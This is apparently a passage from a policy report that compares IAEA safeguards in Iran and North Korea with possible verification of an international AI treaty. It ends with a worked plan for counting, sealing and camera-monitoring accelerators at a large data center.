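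The general fear has some basis. In 1999, US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A special UN commission ran those inspections, not the IAEA. But the United States sits on the IAEA's Board, so it receives confidential reports on Iran's facilities without needing a leak. The IAEA's June 2026 report, for example, names the tunnel complex where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. Encrypting camera data does not prevent this, because the United States receives the information through the IAEA's ordinary reporting.

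Iran wants the IAEA to condemn these particular strikes. In response, the agency points to Grossi's statement on the first day of the attacks. He said that nobody must ever attack peaceful nuclear facilities, and cited earlier resolutions by IAEA members that call any such armed attack a violation of international law.

### Rebuilding the record after a gap

A camera that is switched back on records only what happens from then on. Inspectors still have to find out what happened while it was off, and they have three kinds of evidence for this.

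**Stored recordings** can close the gap completely if the equipment kept running and nobody tampered with it. Inspectors can then review the pictures as they would have at the time. The recordings Iran held under joint seal could have closed the gap for part of 2021 and 2022. They could not have covered Karaj after the attack, or any workshop after Iran removed the cameras.

**Operating records** can show how much material a plant processed, how much electricity it used and what it bought. The IAEA used such records to reconstruct South Africa's production of highly enriched uranium after the country gave up its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. The South African government wanted the investigation to succeed, but one with something to hide could forge its records. The forgeries would have to agree with each other and with whatever inspectors can measure.

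**New measurements** show what is there now. They can sometimes date past activity, as with the plutonium at Yongbyon, but they can't show what someone has taken elsewhere.

Centrifuges are especially hard to count after a gap in monitoring. A workshop that can make up to 150 centrifuges a month could make 1,800 in a year without cameras. If the operator declares 1,200 and shows inspectors all of them, up to 600 more could still exist. New cameras would record future output but would not reduce this uncertainty, and each additional month without cameras would add up to 150 to the possible total. Purchase records for carbon fiber or special steel might narrow the range if inspectors trusted them.

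Iran's uranium is a better candidate for reconstruction because inspectors had measured it recently. The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is 10.6 times the significant quantity of 25 kg, or enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment.

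The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of this uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If inspectors found exactly 200 kg there, they would still have to account for the other 240.9 kg, which would contain about 145 kg of uranium-235, nearly six significant quantities. It could be under rubble at another site, the bombing could have scattered it, or Iran could have moved it. Inspectors would have to dig, sample debris and compare the results with Iran's account. If the bombing released some of the uranium as gas, they might never recover enough to rule out a diversion.

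If Iran had enriched some of the uranium further, its total weight would no longer match the old figure. Inspectors would have to balance the uranium-235 instead, including whatever was left in the tails. They would also need to know that they had found every place the uranium could be.

The 2025 figure becomes less useful the longer this takes. By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to check this stock for 17 months, although its detection goal for such material is one month. The figure still shows how much uranium Iran has to account for, but it doesn't include anything Iran may have produced since.

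### What the warnings achieved

In 2002, the IAEA's monitoring showed at once that North Korea had broken the freeze. Other governments then had about six months before North Korea, by its own account, finished separating the plutonium, but they did not agree on a response that could stop it.

| Case | Board's finding | Report to the Security Council | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea refuses a special inspection | April 1993 | April 1993 | Called for compliance |
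| North Korea cuts seals and expels inspectors | February 2003 | February 2003 | Expressed concern, with no sanctions until 2006 |
| Iran fails to explain undeclared material and activities | June 2025 | September 2026 | Discussed access in October, with Russia and China able to veto sanctions |

In 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared material, and that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board took almost 15 months to report this finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, argues that the IAEA's statute obliges the Board to report noncompliance and that the Board had repeatedly put this off to give Iran time. Najafi objects that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even a gram of nuclear material in Iran, but the Board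 did not claim that it had.

The Board approved the report by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. In *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told AFP that the report was "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block any action. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, but in November inspectors were still limited to Bushehr.

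The 2015 deal included a procedure for getting around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and hold that the sanctions returned on September 28, which Iran, Russia and China dispute. The procedure could not make every government enforce the sanctions, and it did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

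States have also repeatedly responded to pressure by cutting the IAEA's access. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, days after the Board cut off its technical assistance, and expelled inspectors in 2009 after criticism from the Security Council. Iran removed the 27 cameras in response to one Board resolution and terminated the Cairo agreement in response to another. The Board can avoid provoking a state by staying silent, but then the state can withhold monitoring without consequences. The Board could act more freely if losing one instrument did not mean losing the rest, or if the state stood to lose something it valued as soon as it switched the instruments off.

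Monitoring still did more than provide a warning. For eight years, inspectors used seals to confirm that North Korea was not extracting plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods. Governments knew the size of Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to within a few kilograms until the day the bombing began. Both results depended on the state still expecting to gain something from letting inspectors stay, rather than on force.

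An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would be even harder to enforce, because the United States and China are permanent members and each could veto any measure against itself.

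## Differences between monitoring nuclear material and monitoring computation

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*). Critics rejected the comparison within weeks, and researchers have argued about an "IAEA for AI" ever since. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most common objections she found are that AI has many uses, is hard to detect, changes quickly and is mostly in private hands.

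These objections apply to some monitoring tools more than others. A radiation detector has no obvious use in a data center, but a seal can work on a server rack much as it does on a fuel cask.

### Physical signature

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that the materials in nuclear weapons have unique, measurable signatures, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. They conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI, which is essentially software.

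Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since the same system could help a scientist design a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They say that reprocessing plutonium and enriching uranium to bomb grade, by contrast, have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the difference, because Japan's Rokkasho plant is a civilian reprocessing facility. Still, an instrument on a pipe can tell 5% enriched uranium from 60%, whereas a forbidden training run can use the same chips and power as a permitted one.

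Engineers could try to create the signature that computation lacks. Hatz describes a proposal, based on a US–Soviet missile treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically distinguishable. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker considers mechanisms built onto the chips. But an artificial signature would be less reliable than a natural one, because an operator with the chips in its own building can spend years looking for ways to falsify their records.

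This difference rules out direct equivalents of the IAEA's radiation counters and enrichment monitors. Inspectors also cannot find secret sites by collecting dust, because computation leaves none. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) generally supports controls on chips but acknowledges that chips are harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Seals and cameras are much less affected, because they show whether someone opened or moved a rack, regardless of what its chips were calculating.

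### Copying and conservation

Taking plutonium from a store leaves less of it there, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that someone can copy without removing anything. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading. Users can also cheaply remove its safety restrictions by training it a little further.

Someone who obtains an AI model's weights can skip the training, which takes far more computing power than running the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to this. A person who has learned how to design a bomb, for example, still needs the plutonium to build it.

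Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the training, before there is anything to copy. At that stage something like a material balance is possible, because a data center has a limited number of accelerators and each can work only 24 hours a day:

unexplained chip-days = available chip-days − declared jobs − idle time

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ operations as the standard threshold for extra government scrutiny of a training run. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a run of that size would take about 2.9 million accelerator-days, or 32,000 accelerators working for 90 days.

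Over 90 days, a data center with 100,000 accelerators provides 9 million chip-days, enough for about three runs of 3 million chip-days each. If inspectors could account for the chip-days to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 90,000 chip-days, or 3% of one run. At Rokkasho, a 1% uncertainty in a year's plutonium would be about eight significant quantities.

By this measure, computation is easier to account for than plutonium. But the balance is accurate only if the usage records are, and a cheating operator would probably describe a forbidden run as a permitted one instead of leaving its chip-days unexplained.

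Computation is also harder to check after a gap in monitoring. If a camera fails in a plutonium store, inspectors can measure the plutonium again, but if a usage recorder fails in a data center, they can only recount the chips, not measure what the chips did in the meantime. Duplicate recorders and daily status messages would therefore matter more than they do in a nuclear plant. Inspectors would also have to discover a forbidden training run before it finished, because the model could be copied to unknown locations within a day.

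### Thresholds

The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium because physics limits how far better bomb designs can reduce the amount a weapon needs. By contrast, the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve.

The table shows how this could affect a limit of 10²⁶ operations. It uses the accelerator from the previous example and assumes that the computation needed for the same capability halves every year and that each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. All of these figures are illustrative.

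| Years after the limit is set | Operations for the same capability | Accelerators needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 48 megawatts |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 24 megawatts |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 6 megawatts |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts |

After five years, the 1% uncertainty at the large data center would be enough to hide a whole run. Someone could also do the run at a small undeclared site.

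Baker suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve so that it continues to cover high-risk development, which would mean lowering it. Inspectors would then have to monitor more sites each year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise expects that more computing power may need monitoring over time. Belfield instead describes a threshold that rises over time, so that the rules apply only to a few of the largest systems. This keeps the number of monitored runs small, but capabilities that were once restricted eventually fall below the threshold.

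In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that AI has a natural threshold. They argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually with its performance. They acknowledge that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might create a sharper divide, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

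The IAEA uses its significant quantities and detection deadlines to work out how much nuclear material to check and how often. An inspectorate could not do the same for chips without a stable threshold. A limit could still be useful for a while. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that controls on computing power may delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it, and that society would have to use the extra time to prepare.

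### The speed of change

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspection rules for chemical weapons from 1997 still largely work in 2026. But they estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures for AI would need constant revision. The IAEA's switch to a new passive seal was still under way after five years, enough time for two to ten AI cycles.

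Much of a data center changes more slowly than its software. A camera can monitor the same loading door through several generations of accelerators. Monitoring devices built into chips, and software that interprets usage records, are much more likely to become outdated as the technology changes. If approving a device for one generation of accelerators took three years, operators might already be replacing those accelerators by the time the device was ready.

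Baker proposes starting with a limited system whose legal powers can expand. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA's began with research reactors. This growth took decades, and Iraq came close to building a bomb before states strengthened the inspections.

### Private ownership and secrecy

Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Nuclear inspections also cover private companies, including the operators of the fuel plants in South Carolina and Japan. A state accepts the inspections and then obliges its companies to cooperate. Belfield thinks international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, which would be a manageable number to supervise.

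Protecting secrets during monitoring is harder at a data center than at an enrichment plant. Inspectors can measure the gas in a plant's pipes without seeing the centrifuges, but the evidence of what a company has computed may be the same data it wants to protect. Leaked model weights are also a finished product, whereas a spy with a photograph of a centrifuge still has to build one. Many data centers also process the data of customers who may have no connection with the training that inspectors want to check.

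*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that even an inspection to count chips could reveal other secrets. It says that monitoring individual computing jobs with current techniques would probably be too intrusive for use between states. Customers might also move to the provider least able to monitor them, so uneven rules would put the companies that complied at a disadvantage.

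Baker replies that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is good evidence that states could agree to disclose the locations of data centers. It is weaker evidence that they would allow access to weights, because knowing where a missile is does not let anyone copy it. To protect weights during inspections, Baker relies on methods that preserve privacy, which he says still need to be developed.

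The need for secrecy therefore mainly limits instruments that connect to an operator's computers or read the data those computers process. A camera facing a loading door reveals much less, and a seal on a rack reveals almost nothing.

### Inspectors' pay and expertise

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Employing 275 of these engineers, as many as the IAEA has core inspectors, would cost about $138 million a year even at the lowest salary in that range. That is close to the entire 2022 regular budget of the IAEA's safeguards department.

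Technicians could do most of an AI inspectorate's fieldwork, such as checking seals, counting accelerators and repairing cameras. The inspectorate would need AI engineers to test chip-based devices and to judge whether a computing job matched its declaration. Governments lend the IAEA some of its experts, but borrowing AI experts would be riskier because many of them work for the companies the inspectorate would inspect.

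Keeping experts could also be difficult. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, limits employment to seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it is already losing expertise as a result. An inspector who expected to join an AI company afterward might hesitate to accuse it of cheating.

### Chips as countable equipment

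The best argument for borrowing from the IAEA is that advanced AI depends on physical equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that accelerators are easy to quantify, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed for advanced training in numbers large enough to detect. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each internationally controlled good with both nuclear and other uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He wrote that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of accelerators and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

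*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, since governments can track chips but not algorithms. Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no real counterpart to uranium or plutonium. They cite reports that Nvidia's chips are being smuggled into China on a large scale, and they expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. Belfield acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread training over many sites.

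Smuggling shows that export controls do not stop every shipment, and it makes undeclared data centers more likely. It does not show how well monitoring would work in a country that had agreed to admit inspectors.

Accelerators are more like centrifuges than uranium because they do the processing and are not used up by it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same comparison. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had after the cameras in the workshops stopped, which is a discouraging precedent. Advanced chips come from far fewer factories than centrifuges do, so an inspectorate could count new ones as they left the production line. For chips already sold, it would have to start from declarations that it could not fully check.

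### Evidence from earlier treaties

Baker studied three groups of nuclear agreements: nonproliferation treaties, limits on US and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failures. But there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and any violation that nobody discovered would be missing from the record. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities when its inspections focused on declared ones.

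Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. This depends on developing private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and on an initial verification system that states can expand quickly. The conclusion covers only large training runs on specialized chips. He adds that states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security is a lower priority for them.

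Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, and that 47.4% of inspections under multilateral treaties relied on an international inspectorate, compared with 4.9% under bilateral ones. They therefore argue that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits as a backup.

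The evidence for this is thin. The analysis came from a two-day workshop in April 2026, and the published summary does not give the counts behind the eight- to ninefold difference. If the percentages refer to the database's 99 mechanisms, 4.9% is at most four of them, so a few cases could change the comparison considerably.

The difference may also depend more on what is inspected than on who inspects it. The main examples of remote monitoring are the IAEA's equipment and a network of 337 facilities that detects nuclear tests. Nuclear material and nuclear explosions both produce signals that remote sensors can readily detect, but a forbidden computation may not.

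The database also shows that states often rely on their own surveillance. Ten clauses, all in bilateral treaties, forbid interference with another state's satellites and other means of observation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar rule for a multilateral AI treaty because states would probably use their own methods to monitor power use and track chips.

### Objections to an agency and to its instruments

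In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) observes that people often reject an "IAEA for AI" by judging the organization as a whole. She instead assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools one by one. Assessing the tools separately is useful because some of the best-known objections have little to do with cameras or seals.

Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states act together only once they agree a threat is credible. He thought nobody had yet established a credible way AI could destroy the world. If he is right, states may refuse to create an agency or admit its inspectors, however good its instruments are.

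*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) focuses mainly on enforcement. After finding in 2021 that Syria had violated the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria prevented stronger measures in the UN Security Council. Wasil still values verification because it gives governments reliable information even if they disagree about what to do with it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage likes the idea of such an agency and thinks the comparison between computing power and nuclear material is better than many people believe. But he notes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions.

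Other critics prefer a different kind of institution. Horowitz and Kahn favor standards bodies and regulators such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Afina and Lewis suggest an international agency modeled on the UN's climate science panel. Klyman and Piliero want states to agree on norms of behavior, which could include announcing large training runs in advance.

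Some of these alternatives would still need monitoring. If the United States promised to announce its large training runs, China would need a way to detect unannounced ones. A domestic product regulator might satisfy American consumers without reassuring the Chinese government.

States can also monitor each other without an international agency. Under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States and China could put seals and cameras in each other's data centers on similar terms. They would still face the problems of copied models, shifting thresholds and computations that look alike. Each could also dismiss the other's findings as politically motivated, which is one reason Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international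 inspectorate.

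## Planning IAEA-style monitoring for an AI data center

Inspectors would do much the same work inside a data center whether an international agency or a rival state sent them. They would have to count the accelerators, make sure that none were removed unnoticed, and keep their own equipment running.

### What the proposals take from the IAEA

The most far-reaching proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. The treaty would give each state 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each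 accelerator's location, type and any serial number, and states would update it at least every 90 days.

Inspectors could then use tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. If they still could not rule out forbidden uses, the operator would have to switch the accelerators off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's cameras, sensors and seals as evidence that such monitoring is already routine.

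*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes some of these tools in more detail. Inspectors would check a random sample of accelerators by their identifiers, monitor the exits jointly with the operator, and point cameras at the accelerators to see whether anyone removed, added or altered them. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of accelerators and inspections to count them as highly feasible within a year.

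Krawec, who assessed 24 IAEA tools, rates the present feasibility of a hardware inventory as low. Scher and Thiergart's rating differs mainly because they assume that governments badly want an agreement, whereas Krawec objects that no central body has the power to demand an inventory. She discusses two other tools in detail. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers as medium, and a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records as high, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Such a database might help inspectors find an undeclared site, but it could not show whether a declared site still had all its accelerators.

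In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at the start and then return only occasionally, when the operator replaces hardware, when another state demands an inspection, or on random dates. Between visits, automated sensors would monitor for tampering without being able to detect what the accelerators were computing.

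*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras to protect chips from physical interference. It also calls for both sides to check the design of any monitoring device. Every party would use the same simple, openly published design, and the operator's side could oversee manufacture, scan the finished devices and take a random few apart. The IAEA has its equipment tested for weaknesses that a cheating state could exploit. Checks by both sides would also protect the operator from a device that secretly spied on it.

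Most of this is still only proposed. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. The pilot used confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed test without revealing their data to each other, but it did not test a way to track hardware.

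Data centers already have fences and security cameras, but these belong to the operator. The proposals rely on experience from nuclear plants and arms control for cameras and seals that a foreign inspectorate could trust.

### Declaring and counting 100,000 accelerators

This plan is for an imaginary site with 100,000 accelerators in about 1,400 racks of 72. At the 2025 price of an H100, the accelerators alone would cost about $3 billion.

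The operator starts by declaring the serial number and rack position of every accelerator, including spares and broken ones. Krawec's version of this inventory would also list other processors, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling systems. The operator would submit the inventory confidentially, as states do with their nuclear declarations.

Inspectors then check a random sample. If 1% of the declared accelerators are missing, inspectors who check 300 have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing. But 1% of this site is 1,000 accelerators, which may be too many to leave unaccounted for. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit for a training run in the draft treaty.

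The table applies the sampling formula used at fuel plants to smaller losses. It assumes that two inspectors need five minutes for each check and that each accelerator is about as powerful as an H100.

| Accelerators missing | Time they need for 10²⁴ operations | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one absence | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 300 | 6 |
| 100 | About 10 months | 2,950 | 60 |
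| 17 | Almost 5 years | 16,200 | 340 |

The last row is the smallest group that the draft treaty would require to be registered. Each full check of the site for a loss that small would take one person about a year and a half. A target of 100 accelerators looks more reasonable, at least while that many need most of a year to do anything forbidden.

The sample has to be spread over the whole site. Checking every accelerator in just four racks (288 checks) would save time, but if the operator had emptied 14 racks, inspectors would have only a 4% chance of choosing one of them. Counting all the racks and looking inside each one would reveal the empty ones with much less work, though not racks filled with dummies.

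A printed serial number is also easy to copy onto a worthless part. Inspectors could check the identity of some accelerators electronically, since the H100, for example, contains a secret key for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart caution that nobody knows how well that key would withstand an attack by a determined state. Removing a few accelerators from the sample and testing them on the inspectorate's own equipment would be safer.

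### When repairs break the seals

A seal on a cask of spent fuel can stay closed for years, but a working data center needs constant repairs. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often need maintenance or fail altogether. If technicians serviced an assumed 5% of 100,000 accelerators each year, they would make 5,000 interventions, or about 14 a day. At 2% there would be five or six a day, and at 10% about 27.

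An average rack would need opening about every 100 days, and only about 3% of racks would go a year unopened. With one seal on each rack's front door and one on its back door, the site would have about 2,800 seals, more than a tenth of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. If each repair broke one seal, the site would use 5,000 new seals a year.

If an inspector had to attend every repair and each took half an hour, the 14 daily repairs would fill a working day, every day of the year. The operator could instead save up repairs for a weekly visit. A broken accelerator would then wait three and a half days on average, so about 48 would be out of use at any time, or 0.05% of the site. But if each fault stopped the whole rack, up to 3.5% of the site would be idle. An operator could probably accept losing 0.05% but would resist a loss near 3.5%.

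Repairs also make the inventory outdated. If technicians replaced every accelerator they serviced, about 1,230 serial numbers would change in the 90 days between updates of the draft treaty's register. A sample of 300 accelerators at the end of that period would include about four whose serial numbers didn't match the register, even if the operator were honest. So the operator would need to declare replacements daily, in a mailbox like the ones at fuel plants.

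### Racks, rooms or the whole building

Inspectors could use fewer seals by sealing larger units. The table assumes 14 rooms of about 100 racks each. Its last row shows how many random checks inspectors would need after a lapse in monitoring to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 72 accelerators.

| | Rack | Room | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 1,400 | 14 | 1 |
| Accelerators in each | 72 | About 7,100 | 100,000 |
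| Repairs in each | One every 100 days | One a day | 14 a day |
| Checks after a lapse | 1, as the rack would be empty | 290 | 4,100 |

Rack seals limit the damage from a lapse but create the most work. Room seals would have to be electronic and reusable, because technicians enter every day to replace accelerators and fix cables and cooling. The seal's log would show when someone opened the door, but not what they carried out. Sealing the whole building is impractical while people work in it, so inspectors would have to watch its exits instead.

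A sensible plan would use all three levels: building, room and rack. Inspectors would monitor the building's exits continuously and put electronic seals on the room doors, so that after a lapse in monitoring they would know which rooms to recount. They would reserve rack seals for equipment that seldom needs opening, such as racks that an agreement requires to stay switched off and cabinets that hold network connections. An ordinary IAEA seal might work well for both, provided it also covered the power supply or cables.

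Seals would also work well for broken accelerators. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts a broken accelerator as working until someone certifies its destruction, because a cheater could declare working ones broken. If inspectors came to destroy them every 90 days, and all 14 accelerators serviced each day were beyond repair, about 1,230 would accumulate, enough to fill 17 racks. The operator could pack each week's 96 into a crate and seal it in front of a camera, and the crate would stay shut until the inspectors came, much like a spent fuel cask.

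The same draft requires approval and 14 days' notice before anyone transfers accelerators. The operator would therefore need about 190 spares on site to keep up with repairs while waiting for more. Inspectors could check these spares far more often than the working racks without interrupting operations.

### Watching the exits

Inspectors have to know where all the exits are before they can rely on monitoring them. They would compare the building with its plans and look for extra loading doors, floor hatches and cable routes, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. Harack and colleagues consider these methods well established.

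Searching what passes through the exits is harder. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to hold a missile. An accelerator fits into a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to screen every bag and cart, and probably every person. A radiation detector at the door would not help. On an ordinary day, up to 14 accelerators would move between the racks and the repair area, and inspectors would check each movement through a monitored door against the mailbox.

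Inspectors could not rely on arriving in time to catch someone removing hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A determined crew could remove many racks in that time, so the exits need constant recording.

Cameras inside the rooms would show who opened which rack. With two cameras for every 20 racks, the site would need about 140, a tenth of the IAEA's worldwide stock. If a technician could take an accelerator out of view in a minute, each camera would have to take a picture at least every 30 seconds to record the removal twice. That would produce about 400,000 pictures a day, twice as many as all the IAEA's cameras would take at one picture every ten minutes. Software would have to review almost all of them and distinguish a theft from the day's 14 repairs.

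Putting cameras only at the doors would produce far fewer pictures, about 58,000 a day for ten doors with two cameras each. Door cameras might be enough where inspectors can also search bags, with cameras added in the rooms only at sites where inspectors have found discrepancies.

### Choosing which data leave the site

The operator will want to know whether someone could smuggle out an AI model through the monitoring system, which depends largely on how much data the system sends.

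Suppose the site has 3,000 monitoring devices and each sends a 100-byte status message every day, for a total of 300 kilobytes. At that rate, leaking a model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than 4,500 years. The 400,000 pictures would add about 5 gigabytes a day, even if each took up only as much memory as on the older IAEA camera described earlier. Someone who could hide the model in that stream would need only about three months to leak it.

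The pictures should therefore stay at the site, in storage that neither side can open alone, while the status messages, seal logs and a daily count of movements go to the inspectorate. The host could still keep the pictures and use them as leverage, as Iran did with its recordings. An agreement could reduce that risk by letting inspectors view the pictures at the site every few weeks and treating a refusal as a violation in itself.

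Baker and colleagues propose physical limits on how much monitoring devices can transmit, which would let the operator enforce the 300-kilobyte limit itself. The sensors also need limits on what they record. Harack and colleagues warn that detailed readings of an accelerator's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can reveal the data it is processing. They add that time-stamped readings of, for example, a loud noise could help an adversary locate a secret military site. The simplest precaution for a camera that only has to monitor a door is to leave out the microphone.

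### Setting rules for faults

The agreement should specify what happens when a device fails or a seal breaks. If coolant leaks onto a rack, technicians cannot wait for an inspector, so they need permission to break the seal at once and report it the same day. Inspectors should also accept that an unresponsive accelerator is probably just broken.

Recounting accelerators after a monitoring fault can take a lot of work. Suppose the recording at a loading door fails for ten minutes, long enough for one cart with 72 accelerators to leave. Detecting a loss that small across the whole site would take 4,100 random checks, or about 85 person-days. If the seal logs show that only one room was open at the time, 290 checks are enough. A second camera at the door, on its own power supply, would usually make a recount unnecessary.

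When doubts remain, Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate the specific problem, demand more intrusive monitoring of it, or demand a temporary pause in the cluster's work. States could also impose partial penalties.

The draft treaty's switch-off rule belongs near the end of such a list. If $3 billion worth of accelerators lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million of hardware, before any loss to customers. An inspectorate that shut down the site after every false alarm would soon lose the operator's cooperation, and perhaps the state's. On the other hand, a shutdown takes effect immediately and doesn't need a vote in the Security Council. It would make most sense when the operator has refused to explain a lapse or failed to repair it by an agreed deadline.

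### Which tools carry over

Inspectors could carry out this plan perfectly and still miss a forbidden training run, because none of its tools shows what the accelerators are computing. To address this, the proposals add measurements of power use and network traffic, reruns of some declared jobs on trusted computers, limits on the data that groups of accelerators can exchange, and records that the chips produce.

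Seals and cameras could still support these measurements. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia does not intend the H100's confidential computing to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Someone therefore has to make sure that nobody opens the machine. If an agreement limited the connections between groups of accelerators, an intact seal on a network cabinet could show that the operator had not added a cable inside.

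| IAEA tool | What it can establish in a data center | How well it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory list with random checks | Accelerators present | Usable nearly unchanged | Accelerators are countable and have serial numbers, though some need testing to exclude dummies |
| Mailbox declarations and short-notice inspections | Accelerators present, and repairs declared in time | Usable nearly unchanged | The method does not depend on any property of uranium |
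| Seals on crates, stores and switched-off racks | Equipment disturbed | Usable nearly unchanged | These stay closed for long periods |
| Status messages | Monitoring equipment disturbed or broken | Usable nearly unchanged | They are short and reveal nothing about the computing |
| Seals on working racks and rooms | Equipment disturbed, and when | Usable after redesign | About 14 repairs a day require reusable seals that log each opening |
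| Cameras | Accelerators moved, equipment disturbed | Usable after redesign | Frequent work requires more pictures and better software, and the pictures may contain secrets |
| Monitoring of exits | Accelerators moved | Usable after redesign | Accelerators are small and emit no radiation, so inspectors have to screen bags and people |
| Radiation counters and enrichment monitors | Nothing | Without an equivalent | Computation has no natural signature that separates permitted from forbidden work |
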